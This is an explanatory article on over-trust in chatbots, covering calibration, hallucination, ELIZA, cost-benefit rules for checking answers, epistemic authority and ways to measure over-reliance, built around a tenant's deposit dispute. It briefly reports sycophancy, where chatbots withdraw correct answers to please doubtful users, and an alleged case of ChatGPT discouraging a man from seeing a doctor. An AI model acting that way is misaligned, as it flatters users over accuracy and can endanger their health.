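# Preventing over-trust in chatbots: how users, providers and institutions can use them without giving them too much authority

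## What over-trust in a chatbot is

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current ones, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how writing tends to continue. People consult them about rashes, tax returns, job applications and family quarrels. Over-trust in a chatbot is the belief that it is more competent at a task, or more entitled to decide a matter, than it really is. Trusting a chatbot too little is also harmful, since a person who dismisses a correct answer loses its benefit.

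Suppose a tenant moved out of her flat three weeks ago and has not had her deposit back. She asks a chatbot how many days a landlord has to return it, without mentioning where she lives. The chatbot gives a courteous, well-organised reply that says thirty days and includes a sentence on what the landlord may deduct. The law where she lives allows twenty-one. She marks day thirty in her calendar and agrees by email that the landlord still has time.

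Day thirty passes without a payment. She asks the chatbot what to do now, it recommends the small claims court, and she files a claim the same evening. This may be sound legal advice, but whether to sue also depends on things that no fact about deposits can settle, such as how much the money matters to her, whether she wants a reference from this landlord, and whether she would rather forgive a man who has been ill. She had already credited the chatbot with a competence it lacked when she trusted it about the deadline. By filing the claim on its recommendation, she also handed it a decision that belonged to her, and even flawless knowledge of housing law would not have given it a better claim to make that decision. In both cases she gave the chatbot authority, which means the standing to have one's word accepted without further reasons, or to settle what someone does.

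### Trust, reliance and calibration

Engineers and psychologists developed most of the vocabulary by studying older machines, such as autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and separated trust from reliance. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is a behaviour. They connected the two with a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. The tenant might doubt the chatbot but follow it anyway, because it is Sunday night and a lawyer would cost more than the deposit.

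Overreliance is acting on a chatbot's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output, or not asking for it when it would have helped. Researchers can count instances of both by watching what people do, but they have to ask people about their trust or infer it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability on each kind of task. Lee and See plot trust against the machine's capability. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, points above it show overtrust, and points below it show distrust. They add that trust can be too coarse. It has poor resolution if large differences in capability change it only slightly, and low functional specificity if a person doesn't distinguish between the machine's functions. Suppose a chatbot is right 98 times in 100 when it rewords an email and 70 times in 100 on local housing rules (the figures are invented). A tenant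 who asks both kinds of question equally often and expects it to be right 84 times in 100 on either is correct about the average, but she trusts it too little on emails and too much on housing rules.

That graph's horizontal axis shows only capability, so the graph can't represent the tenant's mistake about the lawsuit. She was wrong about whose decision it was, and more accurate legal advice would not have corrected that.

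Parasuraman and Riley had named the corresponding failures of behaviour in 1997, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Lee and See illustrate misuse with two accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. They illustrate disuse with a probably more common case, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

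Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms. If a fault occurs on one day in a thousand, an alarm that always detects it but also goes off wrongly on one day in a hundred will produce about ten false alarms for each true one. Operators who learn from experience to ignore the alarm are reasoning sensibly, but they will miss the fault when it occurs.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, even when that evidence is correct. The tenant shows it if she finds "twenty-one days" in her lease and concludes that the lease must be out of date. The bias can also lead her to overlook things the chatbot omits. If the law entitles her to an itemised list of deductions and the chatbot doesn't mention this, she may never think to ask for one.

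*When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* (Yarza Navarro-Schär, 2026), a post for the MIT AgeLab, describes a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, while the people around him were urging him to go to hospital. In July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism. If his account is accurate, this is a severe case of over-trust, because he gave the chatbot more weight than contrary evidence from people he knew.

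The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject advice from a program that one would have accepted from a person. People often forgive a program's errors less readily than a human adviser's, and Yarza Navarro-Schär notes that trust often falls too low just after a mistake. Experimental results are mixed, with some showing that people prefer the algorithm's advice. It seems best to treat both over-trust and aversion as tendencies that depend on the task and on recent experience. The same tenant could believe the wrong figure of thirty days in March, discover the error, and then reject a correct answer about her notice period in June.

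### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it approximates the patterns in a huge body of text, usually by having it predict each fragment (a word or part of a word) from the ones before. In post-training, developers adjust it further towards useful and, they hope, accurate replies. To answer the tenant, the model uses her question to compute a probability for every possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Many chatbots now also search the web or work through intermediate steps first, but they still write the reply one fragment at a time.

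A model can reproduce the manner of legal advice perfectly because its grammar, level tone and order of a rule followed by its exceptions recur throughout the training text. The model can still get the number wrong in a sentence such as "Your landlord has 30 days to return the deposit." Pages about different places may contain 21, 30 or 45, and all three make equally good English, so the sentence looks the same whether the number is right or wrong.

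Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave this a mathematical form. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood in a model's output.) They compare writing a statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid, on a test where half the statements are valid and half are errors. Any language model can serve as such a judge, through the probability it assigns to each statement. They prove that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of misjudgment:

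rate of false output ≳ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

The model seldom errs where a pattern separates true from false, as in spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts, even if the training text contains no errors.

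Post-training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. A guess with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.3 minus 0.7, or −0.4, and "I don't know" would score better.

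In May 2025, Kalai and his colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The trial shows how specific a guess can look, but it is no guide to current error rates because newer models have since replaced DeepSeek-V3.

A chatbot is more than autocomplete. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and they attribute errors to fitting a model to the patterns of language, whatever order the words come out in. The deposit deadline is also easier to get right than a birthday, because statutes and advice pages repeat it. A 2026 chatbot that knows the tenant's city and looks up the statute will probably give the correct deadline. Her trouble was that she left out the city and was not asked for it.

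Gulati and Oliver (2026) observe in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that factory operators learn what a machine can and cannot do through training, standard procedures and certification, and that their trust grows slowly as they watch it perform. Chatbot users have had none of this, and base their trust on fluent and relevant prose, a human-like manner, quick and consistent replies, and convenience. Gulati and Oliver conclude from earlier research that trust in chatbots is often higher, quicker to form and less well calibrated than trust in industrial machines, and they call for studies to measure the gap. They also propose that people think of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose goals the deploying company has set. This comparison fits a chatbot with advertising in its replies better than one that a hospital runs for its own staff.

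### ELIZA and Dennett's warning

Worry about over-trust is about as old as chatbots. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, which many regard as the first chatbot. His paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains a method simple enough to carry out by hand. The program scanned a typed sentence for keywords, cut the sentence up with a template, and put some of the pieces into a stock phrase. For example, a template that looked for "you" followed later by "me" matched "It seems that you hate me". The program put the word between them into a frame and printed "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

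ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can ask very basic questions without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum saw that users made the same assumption about the program and read into its replies "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability" that it did not have.

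Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, told the story that made the program famous. His secretary had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of the illusion of understanding, and in a 1976 book he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story is too weak to support that conclusion, because she may simply not have wanted her employer to read over her shoulder. David Berry, in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), could not establish who she was, and he found archive drafts which indicate that someone tidied the program's famous sample conversation before publication.

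Weizenbaum's 1966 paper provides somewhat better evidence, reporting that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum built the program to study how people interpret a machine's output, but never ran the experiments he had in mind. So there are no counts of how many people it fooled or for how long. His diagnosis has lasted, though. He wrote that ELIZA showed how easy it is to create an illusion of understanding, and "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, he later called the idea of a computer as judge or therapist "a monstrous obscenity".

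In a short 2015 essay for Edge, *The Singularity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned of machines "basically clueless in almost all regards being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He thought this danger was nearer than the popular fear of the time, machines more intelligent than people. He expected people to cede this authority in steps that each make sense, adopting the pocket calculator, then satellite navigation, then the diagnostic program. He did not want people to refuse such steps, and wrote that if a system proves better than human experts at diagnosis, doctors are morally obliged to use its results. But he set two conditions, that people not delude themselves about what the machines understand and that they maintain their own skills. He thought the first was very hard to meet, and cited ELIZA as proof of how readily people credit a program with more understanding than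 it has.

"Clueless" no longer describes the leading systems. By 2026 they match or beat human experts on many tests, and Dennett's own reasoning implies a duty to use them wherever they have proved more reliable. Refusing good advice now does more harm than it did in 2015. But Dennett was warning against giving machines more authority than their competence justifies, and that can happen even with a very capable machine. A system may do brilliantly on an exam and still lack the one fact that its answer depends on, such as the tenant's city. High scores also make its remaining errors harder to suspect. Dennett's argument also lets authority increase with competence without limit. That is reasonable for diagnoses and deadlines, which have right answers, but whether the tenant should forgive her landlord doesn't have a right answer in the same sense.

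### Who can act

Users control what they ask, how much of their situation they describe, what they check, and what they finally do. The tenant could have named her city and opened the statute, but she could not have known how often this chatbot gets housing law wrong, because nothing in the conversation shows it.

The provider is better placed to find that out. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic control how the model is trained, how it talks, whether it asks for a missing fact, whether it links to the statute, and what the screen shows about its uncertainty. They have much less control over what she does after she closes the window.

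Institutions such as employers, hospitals, schools, courts and regulators decide which tasks people may give to a chatbot, who has to check the result, and who is responsible for mistakes. Bad decisions here can amount to what Parasuraman and Riley called the abuse of automation, as distinct from misuse and disuse. Designers automate a function, and managers put it into service, without due regard for the effects on the people who work alongside it. Those people are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do, and both misuse and disuse become more likely. A tenants' advice centre that puts a chatbot on its website and gives its one remaining adviser two hundred transcripts a day to approve makes overreliance likely, however sceptical the adviser is.

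## Deciding how much authority to give a chatbot

The tenant could have caught the wrong deadline by checking the statute, but she couldn't have looked up whether to sue. Deciding how much authority to give a chatbot therefore takes more than one test. Three questions cover most cases: how reliable the chatbot is on this kind of task, whether checking its answer is worth the effort, and whether a machine should be allowed to decide the matter at all. A user can ask them about a single reply, and an employer can ask them about a job the chatbot will do thousands of times.

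### How reliable is it on this kind of task?

Two tests from 2026 gave nearly opposite impressions of how well chatbots handle political news. In May, Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates other companies' models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and Grok's rate was nearly 52%. The chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of answers on foreign policy.

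In August, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results fared worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood.

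Both results may well be right. Journalists have probably already published rebuttals of any foreign government's false story that is well known enough to appear in a test, and a chatbot can find them. A question about an election may depend on a filing date that appears on few web pages and is wrong on last year's. The scoring also differed. Forum AI counted a single wrong detail as an error, whereas NPR and NewsGuard checked whether the chatbot went along with one particular falsehood. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model and has a commercial interest in outside evaluation, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.

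Judging chatbots to be good or bad at news is too coarse to act on. "Law" is also too broad a category for the tenant, who wants to know how often this chatbot gets a deposit deadline right when she has named her city and it has searched the web.

Results also go out of date. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, describes a study in which 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary by one of the broadcasters, reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy issues. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The 45% figure covers missing and misleading attributions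 as well as false statements, and the providers have replaced their models since October 2025, so it is not the error rate of chatbots today. The study is still a good model for such tests because it used professionals to judge the answers and scored accuracy and sourcing separately.

Users can test a chatbot by asking it a few questions whose answers they already know. This reveals a bad chatbot quickly, but a perfect score is weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable. A chatbot that is wrong one time in twenty will still answer ten questions in a row correctly about 60% of the time, and even one that is wrong a quarter of the time will do so about once in eighteen tries. To be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, a user would need about 300 answers without a mistake. Only providers and independent testers are likely to do that much work.

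The usual ways of judging a source without testing it don't work well for chatbots. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots pose a new challenge. Readers can learn over the years which newspaper to believe on which subject, but a chatbot writes about everything in the same voice. Its accuracy can also change from one day to the next, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* indicates.

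### Is checking worth it?

Suppose the tenant has an estimate of the chatbot's reliability. She can then work out whether to check its answer from four quantities:

- p, the chance that the answer is right
- d, the chance that the check catches an error if there is one
- L, what an error would cost her
- c, what the check costs her in time and money

If she accepts the answer unchecked, her average loss is (1 − p) × L. If she checks, she pays c every time, and she still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses it. That makes c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting one from the other shows that checking is the cheaper course when

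(1 − p) × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. The table shows the calculation for four cases. All the figures are invented, and d is 0.8 in every case.

| Question | p | L | Loss prevented on average | c | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit deadline | 0.95 | $500 | $20 | $10 | Yes |
| Film for tonight | 0.95 | $5 | $0.20 | $10 | No |
| Deposit deadline, better chatbot | 0.99 | $500 | $4 | $10 | No |
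| Larger claim, better chatbot | 0.99 | $50,000 | $400 | $10 | Yes |

The third row shows the cost of too little trust. If people ask the better chatbot a hundred such questions and check every answer, they spend $1,000 to prevent $400 in losses. In the fourth row, the chatbot is just as good, but the stakes are a hundred times higher.

By the same inequality, checking stops being worthwhile once the chatbot's reliability, p, reaches 1 − c ÷ (d × L). That threshold is 97.5% for the $500 deposit and 99.975% for the $50,000 claim. No user could establish from her own experience that a chatbot meets the second threshold. When the possible loss is that large and a check costs little, she should check however reliable the chatbot has seemed.

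The rule assumes that catching an error saves the whole loss, and that a dollar lost matters equally to rich and poor. If losing the money would mean losing her home, she should check even when the expected saving is well below the cost of checking. L should include other people's losses as well. The rule also ignores false alarms, in which the check makes her throw away a correct answer. If the check rejects one correct answer in twenty and each false alarm costs her $50, the expected saving of $20 falls by about $2.40, and the check is still worth paying $10 for. If a false alarm also cost $500, the saving would fall by nearly $24, and she would do better not to check.

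People tend to think about p and L and forget d. A popular, quick check is to ask the same chatbot "Are you sure?" Its d is low because the second answer comes from the same model, with the same training and missing facts. If the chatbot answered thirty days because the tenant never named her city, her follow-up doesn't name it either. The model also computes its second answer from text that includes the first.

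Asking a chatbot the same question again can reveal that it is guessing. When asked for Kalai's birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, and anyone who saw all three would know not to believe any of them. But suppose the model repeats four out of five of its errors about housing rules every time someone asks. Repeating the question then catches at most one error in five. At p = 0.95 and L = $500, this prevents at most $5 of loss on average, while checking the statute prevents $20.

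Some chatbots make matters worse by withdrawing correct answers, because they tend to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy). Suppose a chatbot withdraws one correct answer in ten when the user sounds doubtful. In a thousand conversations, 950 first answers are right and it withdraws 95 of them, while it corrects at most 10 of the 50 wrong ones. An apology and a new figure would then usually mean that the first figure was correct. These rates are invented too, and real ones will differ between models, but the imbalance follows whenever most first answers are right.

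The tenant would do better to ask for a link to the statute, then open and read it. That check is as good as the statute and her reading of it. Seeing a link without opening it adds little. Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors. Asking a second chatbot from another company is more useful than seeing a link but less useful than reading the statute, since the second chatbot may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

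### Is this something a machine may settle at all?

The rule applies only to questions whose answers can be right or wrong. Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, thought that some matters should stay with people even if a computer could handle them. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgment. He argued that a computer has not lived a human life, so it can have at best a description of grief or disgrace. Some roles, such as a therapist's, depend on respect and understanding between people, and he thought it wrong to put a machine in them however well it performed. He also worried that nobody would feel responsible for the output of large programs that nobody fully understood.

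In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained people with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a student would pass. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well. In a 1979 paper, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even crude formulas, which gave every factor the same weight, tended to beat the experts. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas a person's judgment shifts with tiredness or with the previous case.

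Meehl and Dawes concluded that refusing the better predictor harms people. If doctors choose the right treatment for 700 patients in a thousand and a formula would choose it for 750, then 50 patients get the wrong treatment because somebody preferred a human decision. Dawes recalled overhearing a young woman complain that a university had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview, and ask how it could know what she was like. He answered that it couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have changed that. In his Edge essay, Dennett expects people to face the same choice in every field where machines prove reliable, and predicts that they will take "reliable results over the human touch".

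Meehl allowed people to overrule a formula when they knew a decisive fact it didn't account for. For example, a formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday when he has just broken his leg. But experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions, and on average their corrections make the predictions worse.

This research is strong evidence, but only for outcomes that someone can record and compare with the prediction. The formulas also came from records of similar cases. A chatbot has no such record on a given task until somebody tests it, so the tenant can't assume it predicts court cases well just because formulas predict parole violations well.

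Most real decisions combine a prediction with a valuation. The tenant's chance of winning in small claims court is a prediction. If a well-tested system puts it at 80%, with $500 at stake and a $60 fee, suing is worth $340 on average. Meehl and Dawes would be right to object if she rejected that estimate because a machine had produced it. Whether she wants to take a sick man to court for $340 is the valuation. No later event can show her valuation to be wrong in the way a judgment against her would show the prediction to be wrong, so no machine can build up a track record on it. Weizenbaum's argument is strongest here, and it doesn't depend on his claim that computers understand nothing, which is much harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 1976.

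A chatbot may still help with the valuation, for instance by listing considerations she has overlooked. But the choice is hers, though people sometimes hand such choices over to chatbots in real conversations.

### Should its word replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons once an authority has given its view, even on plain matters of fact. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a survey of the debate, gives several definitions of an authority over belief. On one, an authority is someone a person believes to be in a much better position to know. On another, the authority must actually be in that position, and on a third, the person must also believe that it is. When a user over-trusts a chatbot's competence, the chatbot meets only the first definition. The authority's advantage must be substantial, since an adviser who is right 80% of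 the time is hardly an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority can also vary with the subject, the time and the stakes.

Linda Zagzebski defends the strictest view of deference, which philosophers call preemption. As Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, preemption means that once a person learns what an authority believes, that fact replaces any other reasons she had on the matter. If the authority had believed the opposite, that would have been the person's reason instead. Zagzebski considers such deference justified when a person conscientiously judges that it will serve her better than working the matter out for herself. Zagzebski also counts thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities, so a chatbot's lack of beliefs would not disqualify it.

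The main argument for preemption, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, rests on track records. Suppose the chatbot is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions about housing and the tenant on 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32 of every 100 questions, and the chatbot will be right on 28 or 29 of those. If she always follows the chatbot, she will be right 95% of the time. If she follows her own answer in half of the disagreements, she will be right 82.5% of the time.

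Authorities can still miss things. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński about his time as a trainee pilot. Bocheński had carefully calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route. The instructor then took off without explaining why, and Bocheński followed him. That may have been wise, but nothing in the story shows that the instructor had considered his pupil's reasons.

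Jäger also reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that two independent reasons for a belief support it better than one. For example, suppose that the tenant's deadline is either twenty-one or thirty days, that no other evidence supports one figure over the other, that leases state the deadline correctly 80% of the time, and that the chatbot's errors are independent of the lease's. The chatbot's answer is thirty. If the lease also gives thirty, the chance that the chatbot is right rises from 95% to almost 99%, and a check prevents only about $5 of loss, less than it costs. If the lease gives twenty-one, the chance falls to about 83%. The chatbot is still more likely to be right than the lease, but the value of a check rises from $20 to about $70. A tenant who let the chatbot's answer replace the lease would notice neither change. She would do best to keep her own evidence and use it to decide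 when to check, without treating it as permission to believe whichever figure she prefers.

Defenders of preemption have a reply to the case in which the tenant reads the statute herself. Constantin and Grundmann, whom Jäger discusses, hold that a question leaves the authority's domain once a layperson has a method of answering it that is at least as good as the authority's. For example, when an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, anyone can go outside on a clear night and look. Jäger finds this view odd because it means that the astronomer loses her authority on the point even when people do see the comet. Either way, the tenant should go by the statute.

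The more general argument for deference is that people overrate their own reasons. *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, a 2021 chapter, makes this argument about human experts and links unrestricted critical thinking to the spread of conspiracy theories. Jennifer Lackey, in *To preempt or not to preempt*, argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them (preemption). Many critics of preemption, including Jäger, accept it for someone who is completely clueless and is dealing with a highly reliable authority. A tenant who has no lease and no knowledge of the law is in that position about the deadline, provided she knows that the chatbot is reliable on deadlines.

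In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald argues for counting AI systems as authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, describes the problem Hauswald starts from. On the standard view, an epistemic authority knows or understands more than a novice, but language models seem to know and understand nothing. Yet users stand in much the same relation to them as novices do to experts. Hauswald proposes changing the standard view. On his account, deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as indicators of the truth, which is sound if they reliably match the facts. If they do, the tenant can defer to a chatbot about the deadline as she defers to a thermometer about her fever.

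In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but argues that the familiar objections to preemption, or replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict, apply to them with more force. A good record makes a system look infallible, so users assume that it has considered whatever they know themselves. Systems that also choose what people read can keep them from seeing evidence against the systems. A tenant who asks the chatbot to summarise the statute instead of reading it has this problem on a small scale. And when a system gives a verdict without reasons, a user who drops her own reasons no longer has any for what she believes.

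Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and offer no reasoning that users can follow. This is less true of chatbots in 2026, many of which display intermediate steps. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that these displays encourage people to see a chatbot as a superior mind and to rely on its text instead of checking the facts.

On Lange's alternative, an AI authority's output is one strong reason among others. The user defers by default, except when the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when she has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. The tenant's unstated city and the broken leg are both examples of the last exception. Meehl's warning about experts who find such exceptions too often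 applies to Lange's users as well.

The proposal is sensible but hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because it has no defined domain and nobody has validated it for everything people ask. Lange himself says few current systems will qualify as authorities. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close, because they perform a narrow task, have been clinically validated and are used by doctors who can question odd results.

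Mizrahi would not treat language models as authorities. He argues from indifference that if a model's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without regard for whether it is true, the model doesn't deserve the respect due to an authority. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that models can bullshit but don't have to if they have suitable guardrails. An instrument can be worth believing without caring about the truth, as a thermometer is. Indifference becomes a problem when the instrument is used outside the conditions in which somebody has tested it. A conscientious housing adviser asks which city the tenant lives in because he wants to get the answer right, while a chatbot will ask this only if its developers have trained it well enough to do so.

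Mizrahi also argues that a model can't take responsibility for what it produces. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a widely accepted view that scientists must trust one another as well as rely on one another, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions. Accountability can give the tenant a reason to check less, even when it doesn't make an answer more likely to be true. Suppose a lawyer is no more accurate than the chatbot but has insurance that would repay $400 of a $500 loss. A wrong answer from the lawyer would then cost her $100, and checking would save her only $4 on average, so she can reasonably take the lawyer's word where she ought to check the chatbot's.

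In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Termine and Facchini deny that AI systems can be experts, since expertise requires understanding, but argue that a person who has properly mastered such a system can form an expert pair with it. The tenant who names her city and opens the statute is at least closer to that than the one who copied a number into her calendar. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori defend AI as a potential source of authority and see it as a new case that may be both instrument and expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis, doubts that redefining concepts to suit AI, as Hauswald does, solves the important questions. That doubt seems fair for someone trying to find a deadline, because under any definition she still needs to know how often the chatbot is right and what happens to her if it is wrong.

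### A ladder of authority

Authority to act also comes in degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) described ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts on its own while ignoring the human. Systems in between suggest an option, carry it out if the human approves, or give the human a limited time to veto it. They also divided work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it, and noted that each can have its own level of automation. The ladder below condenses their scheme to five rungs that suit a chatbot.

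| Rung | In the tenant's case | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | It states the deadline | She has given it the facts that the answer depends on, and checks whenever the rule favours it |
| Suggests | It proposes a reminder, a formal demand or a claim | She knows what she wants well enough to reject all of them |
| Drafts | It writes the formal demand | She could recognise a wrong sentence, and reads every one |
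| Decides | It works out which deductions the landlord may make, and she accepts the result | The question has a right answer, tests show that the chatbot does at least as well as whoever would otherwise decide, and someone answers for its mistakes |
| Acts | It sends the demand once the deadline has passed | Mistakes are cheap or reversible, it can do nothing beyond the task, and someone can stop it |

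Asking a chatbot for a draft gives it more authority than asking for a suggestion, because a draft contains many small decisions that the reader may not notice. For example, a tenant who only skims a drafted letter before sending it may miss a threat of legal action in the third paragraph, and so let the chatbot set the tone of the dispute.

The largest step is from drafting to deciding, because nobody then checks each answer before it takes effect. In the checking rule, d drops to zero and the full average loss, (1 − p) × L, remains. For a demand letter with $500 at stake, that loss is $25 if the chatbot gets 95% of letters right and $5 if it gets 99% right. If letting it send the letters unread saves the tenant $10 of her time, and she would make no mistakes herself, only the more accurate chatbot is worth using this way. If she would get one letter in twenty wrong anyway, even the 95%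 chatbot adds no errors and saves her the time. It is also a mistake to keep a person in charge of a task that the chatbot does better, unless the task is one of those that should stay with her. The law also restricts some automated decisions, regardless of the average loss.

A user can give a chatbot different levels of authority over different parts of the same job. A tenant in a dispute with her landlord might give it a high level of authority over the paperwork, letting it look up the law, fill in the claim form and even submit it, while she alone decides whether to sue.

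A chatbot may also need to be given less authority even if it hasn't made a mistake. Providers replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name, and the old model's record is only a partial guide to how the new one will perform. A tenants' advice centre that let last year's version send reminder letters unread should go back to having someone read them before they are sent for a while after the change.

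## Measuring over-trust

Suppose a tenants' advice centre wants to know whether its volunteers trust their chatbot too much. Testing the chatbot shows how often it will give them a wrong answer. The centre also needs to measure what share of wrong answers the volunteers accept and what share of right answers they reject.

### How to run a test

The centre first sets the chatbot's accuracy by choosing ten housing questions with known answers and giving the chatbot hidden instructions to answer five correctly and five wrongly. It varies which five from one volunteer to the next, so that the hard questions aren't always in the same group. Waiting for natural errors would take too long, since a chatbot that is wrong one time in twenty makes only about 20 mistakes in 400 answers.

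The centre also needs to know what people answer without help. It could ask each volunteer for her own answer first, then show her the chatbot's and let her change her mind. This shows who switched, but people who have committed to an answer may think harder about the advice, so the test may prevent some of the errors it is supposed to count. Designers sometimes add such a step on purpose and call it cognitive forcing. Alternatively, the centre can randomly assign volunteers to work alone or with the chatbot. This doesn't change how people behave, but it only shows group averages.

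Then the centre counts two kinds of error. Suppose 40 volunteers answer ten questions each with the chatbot's help, with these invented results:

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer gives the chatbot's answer | 180 | 120 |
| Volunteer gives another answer | 20 | 80 |

The volunteers followed the chatbot's advice in 120 of the 200 cases where the advice was wrong, an over-reliance rate of 60%. They rejected it in 20 of the 200 cases where it was right, an under-reliance rate of 10%. If the centre counted only over-reliance, it could get a perfect score by telling everyone to ignore the chatbot, even though under-reliance would then rise to 100%.

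Volunteers would have given some of the 120 wrong answers even without the chatbot. If people working alone give the same wrong answers 20% of the time, the chatbot accounts for only about 40 of the 60 percentage points. The 60% also has a margin of error of about seven points either way. In practice the margin is larger, because five answers from one volunteer are weaker evidence than single answers from five volunteers.

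Satisfaction scores don't measure over-trust. The tenant would probably have given the chatbot's answer about the deadline five stars, because she read it long before she could have discovered that it was wrong. Trust questionnaires come closer, but a trust rating of six out of seven may be far too high for one chatbot and about right for another.

### How often people follow wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 preprint by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School, reports a test of this kind on 1,372 people in three experiments.

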